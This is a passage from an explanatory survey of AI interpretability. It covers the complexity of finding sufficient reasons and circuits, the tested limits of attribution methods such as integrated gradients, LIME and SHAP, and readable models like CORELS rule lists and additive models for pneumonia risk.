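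The result for decision diagrams is more surprising, since finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people usually regard as easy to read. But a tree always provides some sufficient reason without extra computation, namely the answers along the path it took. If a tree for the loan model tested for the guarantor first, then savings, then the job, the path for (1, 1, 0) would list all three facts, which is one more than necessary but something most readers could accept.

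Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are easier to explain on every question. Counting is harder for perceptrons, although a polynomial-time method can estimate the count to within any chosen percentage. Under standard assumptions, no such method exists for multilayer networks. Barceló and colleagues also found some evidence that deeper networks are harder to explain. If the number of digits in the weights is limited and a further unproved assumption holds, finding the smallest input change that flips the output is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36.

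They do not claim that their measure is the right definition of interpretability, and it clearly omits whether a person can understand the explanation. A computer might find the smallest sufficient reason for an image label in a millisecond, but if that reason is a list of 400 pixel values, it won't help anyone understand the label.

### Searching for circuits inside a network

Sufficient reasons concern only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers in mechanistic analysis try to explain a model by its internal parts, often by looking for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out a task. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard many of these searches are in multilayer networks.

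Their central example is the sufficient circuit, a set of neurons that reproduces the network's output when all the others are off. A circuit can be sufficient locally, for particular inputs, or globally, for every possible input. In the textbook's network, ablating h2 changes the output only when both inputs are on, so h1 alone is a sufficient circuit for the other three cases. A researcher who tested only those three would wrongly conclude that h2 does nothing.

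| Question | For given inputs | For every input |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most k neurons? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can ablating at most k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Can copying at most k activations from a run on another input also carry over its output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Is there a set of at most k neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
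| Which neurons are active on one set of examples but not on another? | in P | open |

Hard problems sometimes become manageable when some quantity stays small. For example, a researcher can find out whether a behaviour survives the loss of any combination of 10 chosen neurons by trying all 1,024 combinations, however large the rest of the network is. Problems like this are called fixed-parameter tractable. By contrast, searching the whole network for a small circuit can take far more runs as the network grows. Trying every set of five neurons takes about 8 trillion runs in a network of 1,000 neurons and about 8 × 10²⁷ in a network of a million.

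Adolfi and colleagues prove, under a standard conjecture, that this difficulty remains for sufficient circuits even when the circuit is small and the network has few layers, few inputs and outputs, and small weights. Such a network can still have very wide layers, so the circuit could be in many places. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even in a network with one hidden layer.

Accepting a slightly larger circuit doesn't help much. No polynomial-time method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or let the user set an arbitrarily small limit on the percentage by which the circuit exceeds the smallest. Nor can a polynomial-time method succeed with high probability on every network, or fail on only a few networks. These results alone don't rule out a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

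Finding a circuit is easier if it only has to be quasi-minimal. Such a circuit contains at least one neuron whose removal is known to break the behaviour, but its other neurons may be superfluous. For a given input, a researcher can find one by switching neurons off one by one until the output changes and then restoring the last one, which takes at most one run per neuron. Adolfi and colleagues point out that a popular automated method published by Conmy and colleagues in 2023 works in much the same way, removing parts whose loss has little effect. They argue that this explains its mixed record. The method often finds something real, but it can't be expected to find the smallest circuit or one that holds for every input. A network may also contain several circuits that pass the same test.

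### What changed when the Exponential Time Hypothesis fell

For decades many researchers also relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, a version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT takes at least about 2^(cn) time for n variables in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by an internal model, that the hypothesis is false. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Anthropic soon released its own proof and that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass have since found an elementary 18-page one.

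The result does not show that P equals NP, so the NP-hardness results for explanations still hold. OpenAI's method takes time of roughly 2^(n·log log n/√(log n)), which eventually falls below 2^(cn) for any c > 0 but still grows much faster than any polynomial. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives 2^√n as a simpler example, since it grows more slowly than any such exponential but faster than any fixed power of n.

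Lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis no longer have a proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding k points in a network that are all connected to one another. The hypothesis implied that no method could do much better than trying every set of k points. That may still be true, but it would have to be proved another way.

This slightly affects the theorems about circuits. The results about shallow networks and small circuits assume that certain problems, including the search for k connected points, are not fixed-parameter tractable. The hypothesis implied this assumption, so there is now one less reason to believe it, though nobody has refuted it.

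OpenAI's method makes no practical difference to explaining actual models. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with over 39,000 digits. The method also applies directly only to SAT with clauses of a fixed length, and translating another problem into that form can add so many variables that the gain disappears.

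### The Complexity Gap Theorem

Another result is about whether a short explanation exists at all, rather than how long it takes to find. Under the Complexity Gap Theorem in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025), any explanation significantly simpler than a model must give a different output from the model on at least one input. Cheng's argument about unexplainable abilities uses a theorem of this kind.

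Rao measures a model's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the same output as the model for every input. With this definition, the proof is short. Suppose that an explanation simpler than the model matched it on every input. The explanation's shortest program would also compute the model, so the model's shortest program could be no longer than the explanation's. This contradicts the assumption that the explanation was simpler.

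The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that large networks lack short explanations. Kolmogorov complexity depends on what a model computes, not on how many weights it has. Suppose a network with a billion weights only reports whether exactly one of its two inputs is on. It has the same tiny complexity as the textbook's network, and the phrase "exactly one input is on" explains its outputs perfectly. Nobody knows the Kolmogorov complexity of a large language model, and no general method can calculate it. The measure also ignores how a model works, so it treats the textbook's network and its alternative as the same model.

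The theorem guarantees only one mistake, which might be on an input that never occurs. Rao tries to show that errors can be much more common. Rao states that if a model's outputs are chosen at random, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This claim is too strong, because a copy of the table missing only its last few entries would be wrong on almost no inputs. The proof's counting argument does work for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table. But random tables lack the patterns that developers train models to learn.

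Rao also shows that, near a given input, an explanation that only has to hold there can be at least as accurate as the best explanation of the same length for the whole model. This is consistent with the straight-line formula for the textbook's network, which was right for small changes but not for larger ones.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness theorems describe the worst case. They show that no fast method works for every multilayer network, including networks built to encode a difficult logical formula. Explanations may be much easier to find for a network trained on photographs. SAT is NP-complete, but programs for solving it work reasonably well on many formulas that come up in practice. Adolfi and colleagues note that researchers could use these programs for the circuit questions that are NP-complete, though not for those in higher classes.

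They accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easier to find. For example, a search is more likely to succeed if a network contains many circuits for the same behaviour. They think the evidence so far is against this, because existing search methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. These failures are a good reason to be cautious about the methods, but they are weaker evidence that the networks lack helpful structure, since a poor method can fail on an easy problem.

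The theorems also concern exact answers, and some approximate answers take little computation. Suppose a bank says that income and debts alone determined a decision. Proving this for every possible application may take too much computation, but an auditor can fill in the other entries at random and run the model. If 1% of the combinations would change the decision, 500 random trials will include at least one of them more than 99% of the time. So if no trial changes the decision, the auditor can say with some confidence that the reason holds for nearly all applications. But if only one combination in a trillion changes the decision, the auditor will almost certainly miss it, even if a developer put it there on purpose.

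## Attribution methods tested against known answers

Finding the facts that settled a decision can take too much computation in a large network, and a sufficient reason doesn't rank the facts it contains. Attribution methods instead score each part of an input, such as a pixel of an image, a word of a prompt or an entry on a loan form. The score is meant to show how much that part contributed to the output. These methods produce scores for any model, whether or not the scores are right, so researchers have tested them on models for which they already knew the answer, often because they had built it in.

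### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest method computes the gradient of the output with respect to the inputs, which is how fast the output would change if each input rose by a tiny amount. For the model 3·x1 − x2, the gradient is 3 for x1 and −1 for x2 whatever the input, and these two numbers describe the model's behaviour completely. In a neural network the gradient depends on the input, and it can mislead even when there is only one neuron. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

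f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, because a tiny change in x doesn't change the output. But the output is 1 rather than 0 because x is well above 0.

Their own method, integrated gradients, compares the input x with a baseline b that stands for an absence of information, such as a black image. It moves from the baseline to the input in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each input has moved:

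IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 along half of the line and 0 along the other half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline, a property known as completeness. Approximating the integral takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

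The choice of baseline can matter a great deal. With a black baseline, a black pixel is identical to the baseline, so its score is always 0, even if the network recognises black cats by their colour. Sundararajan and colleagues defended their method as the only one of its type with certain desirable properties. Other researchers found counterexamples to this claim, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove corrected versions of it in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. But a method can have all of these properties and still not answer the user's question.

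One required property of integrated gradients is that two networks with the same output for every input must get the same scores, however differently they work inside. This is reasonable if someone only wants to know which inputs mattered. It also means that the scores can't show how a network does its calculation and can at best be accurate about its behaviour.

### LIME's local approximation

LIME needs no gradients, only the ability to run the model. To explain how a model labelled a photograph, it divides the picture into patches of similar pixels and makes many copies with random patches greyed out. It runs the model on every copy, and then looks for a simple formula g, a weighted sum over the patches, that comes close to the model's outputs f. The formula should make this total as small as possible:

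Σ π(z)·(f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z is an altered copy and D is its distance from the original x. The user sets σ, which determines how quickly a copy's importance falls with distance. The user also limits the number of patches in the formula to keep it readable.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* and tested it on simple classifiers of book and DVD reviews that used no more than ten words for any review. LIME's explanations included over 90% of the words that the classifiers used. They also deliberately built the wolf classifier to rely on snow. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before they saw LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards.

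In both tests the right answer was a short list of words or patches, which is also the form of LIME's explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that LIME can't explain a model that labels brown-tinted photographs as "retro", since no single patch is responsible for the tint. LIME's weighted sum can also fit poorly if the model behaves in a complicated way even close to the original input.

### Shapley values for a loan score

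Shapley values divide a joint result fairly among the people who contributed to it. The idea comes from game theory, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made it the basis of SHAP. To find a factor's Shapley value, we add the factors one at a time, note how much the output changes when that factor is added, and average the change over every possible order.

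Suppose a loan model scores applicants from 0 to 1, and two factors can raise the score: a good income and low debt. An applicant scores 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with only a good income, 0.3 with only low debt, and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Change due to income | Change due to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
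| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.45 and debt gets 0.25. Together they make 0.7, which is the difference between 0.9 and 0.2, so Shapley values are complete too. For n factors, the general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!·(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S of factors that leaves out factor i, and v(S) is the output when only the factors in S are present. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the factors in which exactly those in S come before i. With two factors, the fraction is always ½.

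These Shapley values don't show that the two factors interact. The good income alone adds 0.3 to the model's output and the low debt alone adds 0.1, but together they add 0.7. The Shapley calculation splits the extra 0.3 equally between them. Another model could give 0.2 with neither factor, 0.65 with only the good income, 0.45 with only the low debt, and 0.9 with both. It has no interaction, but its Shapley values are also 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt. If the bank approves loans from an output of 0.6, this model would approve an applicant with a good income and a high debt, while the original would refuse the same applicant. The Shapley values can't be used to predict this difference because they are the same for both models.

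Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values combine completeness with two other properties: factors missing from the input score zero, and a factor's score never falls when a change to the model makes that factor count for more. But other methods can have good properties too. When a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and these rise from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because raising the second above 1 changes nothing. Shapley values give each input ½, because neither has any effect without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice "somewhat subjective".

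Shapley values are hard to compute exactly for real models because the number of sets doubles with each additional factor, from 4 for two factors to about a million for 20. Programs therefore usually estimate the values from a sample of sets. One such program, KernelSHAP, fits a weighted sum much as LIME does, but it weights the sampled sets so that the sum's coefficients approximate the Shapley values. Most models also need a value for every input, so it is unclear how to treat a factor as absent. SHAP averages the model's outputs over values that the missing factors might have had, but its faster versions choose these values without regard to the known ones. The model may then score unrealistic cases, such as a 19-year-old pensioner, and the results can affect the explanation for an ordinary applicant.

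### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

For images, programs usually display the scores as a heatmap, with the most important pixels brightest. A heatmap that highlights a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird". *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) tested whether such heatmaps depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random numbers, working back from the output layer towards the input. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, without learning what any object looks like. A heatmap that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases.

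Plain gradients passed both checks, and so did GradCAM, which finds important regions from the activations of a late layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced nearly the same heatmaps after the weights were randomized. Those heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without having learned anything. With integrated gradients, whether a pixel counted for or against the label soon bore no relation to the original scores, but the outline of the bird remained visible. A person judging by eye could therefore have mistaken a heatmap of a random network for a real explanation.

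Later research made the checks look less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) tested guided backpropagation on pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label, and reports that the method highlighted the right object and passed. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeats the weight check with newer methods and finds that the heatmaps of LIME and KernelSHAP keep much of their visual structure even when every layer is random, because both methods take their patches from the image. A heatmap that looks similar after the weights are randomised is therefore not always a sign of a bad method. Passing the check is also weak evidence in a method's favour, since scores can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

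### Planted signals and false alarms

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran a later, more demanding test in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planting known signals in the training data. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some training sets, every image of one class carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on such a signal if adding it to other images changed the predicted label to that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained normal networks in which this happened less than 10% of the time.

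They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlights only the planted signal. A similarity of 1 means that the two are identical, and scores above 0.75 count as high. These are the results for images with the hospital tag:

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
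| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the image. The methods highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the ideal heatmap slightly better in the network that ignored the tag, so a bright tag was no evidence that the network used it. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

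The researchers also concluded that the heatmaps would not reveal the problem to an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. Their results are less clear-cut, because for three of the four methods the heatmaps of faulty and normal networks were only weakly similar. But an engineer who has just one network can't make that comparison, and a heatmap of an image without a tag can't highlight the tag. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can expose an unknown signal, and concludes that some may.

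### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same decision, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words. For a network that predicted defendants' risk scores from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs sometimes ranked the facts in roughly opposite orders. Agreement was much better in some cases. For example, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of image patches had a correlation of 0.90.

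Disagreement between two methods doesn't by itself show that either is wrong. In the example where the model returns the smaller of two inputs, integrated gradients and Shapley values give different scores because they define a contribution differently, and both calculations are correct. A user needs to know which definition fits the decision they are making.

Krishna and colleagues found little sign that practitioners choose in this way. They showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. People chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option, but the gradient multiplied by the input only 7.0% of the time. Many gave general reasons, such as a method's theory or how recent it was, and about a third preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. Intuition is a poor guide here, because an accurate explanation of a model that has learned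 something absurd should look absurd. Of 14 people who had met such conflicts in their own work, 12 either used a personal rule of thumb or had no way to resolve them.

Research cited by Krishna and colleagues has shown that a developer can also disguise a biased model so that methods such as LIME and SHAP make it appear unbiased.

### Why complete scores can be no better than guessing

SHAP is popular partly because of its mathematical guarantees, but Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that those guarantees are part of the problem. Their theorem concerns questions about what would happen if an input changed, such as whether a higher income would help an applicant. It applies to every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear in their sense if, whenever a model adds up a separate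 function of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

Suppose two loan models each add an amount for income to amounts for other facts. The applicant earns £30,000, and the baseline is an income of zero.

| Income | Amount added by model A | Amount added by model B |
|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 |
| £15,000 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| £30,000 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| £45,000 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Any complete and linear method must give income a score of 0.4 in both models, since that is the difference between the amounts at £30,000 and at zero. But a pay rise would help the applicant under model A and hurt under model B. Someone who sees only the score has to give the same answer for both models, so they will be wrong about one. If they instead answer at random, saying "a rise would help" with probability p, they are right about model A with probability p and about model B with probability 1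 − p, but someone who had never seen the score could do just as well.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result in the same way. For any score and any behaviour near the applicant's income of £30,000, some model has both, because changing what a model does far from that income can produce the score without affecting what it does nearby. The proof requires a baseline that includes values away from the applicant's and a type of model flexible enough to bend in a few places, such as a neural network.

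A score of zero can mislead in the same way. The textbook's network outputs 0 both when its two inputs are on and when they are off. With "both off" as the baseline, Shapley values and integrated gradients therefore give each input a score of zero when both are on, just as they would for a model that always outputs 0. But switching off just one input changes the network's output to 1.

The theorem is about the worst case, and every method Bilodeau and colleagues consider gives the right answer for a model that is a plain weighted sum. They therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the true answers by changing one input at a time and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables,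 probably because those networks were simpler, but no method did much better than guessing on the images.

They advise choosing a specific question first and then testing the model directly to answer it. To find out whether a network is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark, an auditor can change those pixels at random and see whether the output changes. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect a specified level of sensitivity more than 90% of the time without any false alarms, if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, so this works only for narrow questions.

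A different theorem concerns inputs that carry nearly the same information, such as income and tax paid. Retraining a model may produce one version that relies mostly on income and another, equally accurate, that relies mostly on tax. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and order every pair of inputs. A bank could avoid the conflict by reporting income and tax as tied, but the explanation would then not show which one its current model relies on more.

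### Where post hoc explanations can help

Oh's *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) accepts that many attribution methods perform badly but still defends their use in science. Human experts often make good decisions and then give partly reconstructed reasons, and people still learn from them. Oh argues that an approximate explanation can likewise lead to knowledge if its users state its limits and test what it implies. This resembles Fleisher's reply to the rationalisation objection but puts more emphasis on testing. For instance, if a model that diagnoses disease gives a protein a high score, researchers can hypothesise that the protein is linked to the disease and look for that link in patients.

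Oh's defence excludes generative models, such as language models, and any method that does no better than random scores. The second exclusion sets aside much of the difficulty, because a method may beat chance on one question and fail on another, and users have to find out which case they are in. The gradient is reliable for small enough changes. A heatmap can support an existing suspicion about a visible signal if the user adds the signal to an image and examines the score for the class it should favour. The user should then remove the signal and see whether the label changes, because the 2022 experiments produced false alarms.

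Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have altered the decision, without using attribution scores. The original loan model gives an applicant with a good income and high debt a score of 0.5, below the 0.6 the bank requires for approval. A counterfactual explanation would be: "With low debt, your score would have been 0.9 and we would have approved the loan." Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by running it once.

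The smallest change that would alter a decision is very hard to find in multilayer networks, so programs search for a reasonably small one. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019), for example, describes using Shapley values to identify the factors that count for or against a decision. Often several changes are possible, and some, such as being younger, are useless to the applicant. An explanation can also be true of the model but bad advice, since an applicant who pays off a debt, for instance, may use up savings that the model also counts.

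### Attribution in language models

Most early tests used models that take a fixed set of inputs and give one output. A language model generates many tokens, each depending on the ones before it, and it can draw on its training as well as on the prompt. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that these differences make attributions harder to compute and to check.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that removing a word from a prompt and seeing how the output changes may not reliably measure the word's importance. The altered prompt may be unlike anything in the training data, so the change may only show how the model reacts to strange text. They say a faithful attribution must predict the effect of an intervention of a kind the model met in training. Their company, Guide Labs, trained Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on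 text in which some tokens were hidden, so that a hidden token is a familiar input. They report that its average benchmark results are within about 10% of those of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

This training makes the effect of hiding a token more meaningful, but the score still covers only one token at a time. If a prompt states the same fact twice, hiding either statement may change nothing, and both will seem unimportant. The model's prior knowledge causes a similar problem. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes tests in which removing the sentences that a method had identified as the source of a model's answer often had little effect, because the model could write something plausible from memory. The model may still have used those sentences when they were present.

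Researchers also measure success in ways that don't agree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several, such as removing the highest-scoring words, keeping only those words, and checking whether the scores add up to the change in output. SHAP and integrated gradients are complete, meaning their scores always add up this way, but they still failed in the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues. Tests that keep some words can also be unfair, according to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), because a method may do well just by leaving more of the text in place. The paper therefore compares methods only when they keep the same amount of text.

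When a model writes out its reasoning, a number in the prompt may affect the answer indirectly, through an early step. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that traces this influence through the model's own text. Its graphs differ from the attribution graphs that trace features inside a model. On two sets of questions, the method beat direct attribution to the prompt in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The test again measured how the output changed when the highest-scoring parts of the prompt were altered, so it shares the weaknesses of other removal tests.

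Other methods trace an answer to the training data instead of the prompt. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared these methods on three tasks: choosing useful training examples, finding toxic or biased ones, and finding the source of a fact. No method was best on every task, and simpler techniques were sometimes competitive.

Researchers now apply the same formulas to parts of the model itself. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares methods for finding the components a language model needs for a task, with higher scores for better selections. On simple grammar, multiplying each activation by its gradient worked about as well as integrated gradients. On four kinds of arithmetic, the multiplication method scored only 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20 and a method that learns which components to keep scored 1.26 to 1.89. Testing on grammar alone would not have revealed that the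 multiplication method fails on arithmetic.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests attribution scores for 116 features that a sparse autoencoder found in a language model. The researchers changed each feature and measured the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients scores correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effect and had no detectable relation to its direction. The weights of a linear probe, a small classifier that reads information from activations, predicted the direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. A developer who wanted to suppress a behaviour could use the SHAP scores to decide which features to try first, but would have to experiment to learn whether to turn each one up or down.

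## Models built to be simple enough to read

Attribution methods try to explain an already trained model. A developer can sometimes avoid needing them by training a model that people can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made the best-known case for doing so. She argues that an opaque model is usually unnecessary for decisions about loans, bail or medical treatment.

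### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that post hoc explanations are either redundant or unreliable. If a simple explanation always gave the same output as the opaque model, we could use it instead of the model. If it agrees with the model only 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and people who can't tell which ones are wrong can't rely on any of them.

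An explanation can closely match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. Suppose a model predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race in American data, so a rule based on race could match most of the model's predictions even though the model never uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this kind of mistake with COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica fitted its own formula to the scores and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race.

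The dilemma is a strong objection to explanations meant to imitate a whole model, but a weaker one to a true statement about one decision. The three-input loan model described earlier approved every applicant with a steady job and savings. That explanation is exactly right, but it can't replace the model because it doesn't cover applicants without savings.

Approximations can also be useful, as Fleisher argued with the example of the ideal gas law. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that being false doesn't by itself make an explanation bad, but applies a stricter test: an explanation may distort only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law passes at low pressure, where the forces between molecules hardly matter. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution failed because its builders, to save computation, assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms spread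 much further. The model therefore overstated farms' share of the pollution. Sullivan finds that the leading attribution methods and counterfactual explanations often fail this test too.

Rudin's advice is most persuasive when a readable model would work as well as an opaque one and people don't know where an approximation of the opaque model holds. Much therefore depends on how often readable models work that well.

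### Predicting re-arrest with three rules

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built a readable alternative with CORELS, an algorithm that learns short lists of if-then rules. They used the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, who had received COMPAS scores before trial. This is one of the resulting models in full:

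| Check in this order | Predict a new charge within two years? |
|---|---|
| Aged 18–20 and male | Yes |
| Aged 21–22 with 2–3 prior offences | Yes |
| More than 3 prior offences | Yes |
| Anyone else | No |

A 30-year-old with four recorded offences can see that the third rule applies, and that the prediction would change if one of the four had been recorded by mistake. Finding such an error in COMPAS is much harder. Rudin points out that if clerks entered 1% of its factors wrongly, more than half of all questionnaires would contain at least one error.

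CORELS looks for the list that makes this total as small as possible:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005. With about 6,200 training cases, each additional rule has to correct about 31 predictions to be worth including. There are too many possible lists to try them all, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the lowest total that any continuation could reach. If that is higher than the best total so far, it discards the unfinished list and all its continuations. It usually finds the best list in seconds, and proves within about ten minutes that no other list made from the same candidate conditions does better. This dataset is easier than the worst case, in which the problem is computationally hard.

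The researchers trained ten lists, each on nine tenths of the records, and tested each on the remaining tenth. The lists were right 66.5% of the time on average. COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, if a medium or high score counts as predicting a new charge. This difference is much smaller than the variation between test groups. Neither result is impressive, since predicting no new charge for everyone would be right about 54% of the time.

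Both also wrongly predicted new charges for black defendants much more often than for white ones, although the list doesn't use race. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger than white defendants and to have longer records, averaging 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6. Anyone who reads the list can see how age and prior offences could produce the disparity and argue about whether using them is fair.

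The comparison with COMPAS is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity because, according to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its formula would be readable if the company published it. But Angelino and colleagues also compared their lists with random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, and found similar accuracy.

### The asthma rule

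In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models. A less accurate model was made of readable rules, including one that assigned a lower risk of dying to patients with asthma.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent people with both asthma and pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these high-risk patients home.

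The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining without asthma patients, but they didn't know what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

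Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the data with a generalised additive model, which has the form

risk score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + g(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a function of one fact about the patient, and a doctor can view it as a graph. A few terms, like g, cover pairs of facts. The pneumonia model had 56 terms. It again gave asthma patients a lower risk, but a doctor could delete the asthma term or redraw its graph. The graphs also showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too had received earlier or more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, reports that the rule-based model of the 1990s had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Reading one model therefore does not reliably show what another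 has learned from the same data.

The additive model was readable without being less accurate. A common measure of accuracy is AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5. On 4,352 patients held back from training, the additive model scored 0.857, a random forest 0.846 and logistic regression 0.843. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, so they were roughly as accurate as the additive model.

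These scores could not have revealed the asthma problem. The asthma patients in the test group had received the same intensive care, so the false rule would have improved a model's score. Finding the error required a readable model and someone with enough medical knowledge to doubt the rule.

### Rashomon sets

Rudin explains the success of simple models with the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a Japanese film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same event. A Rashomon set contains every model whose accuracy on some data is within a chosen margin of the best. The ten lists that CORELS learned from the Florida records illustrate how such models can differ. Three had an extra rule predicting a new charge for people aged 23–25 with two or three prior offences. A 24-year-old with two prior offences would get opposite predictions from lists trained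 on mostly the same records.

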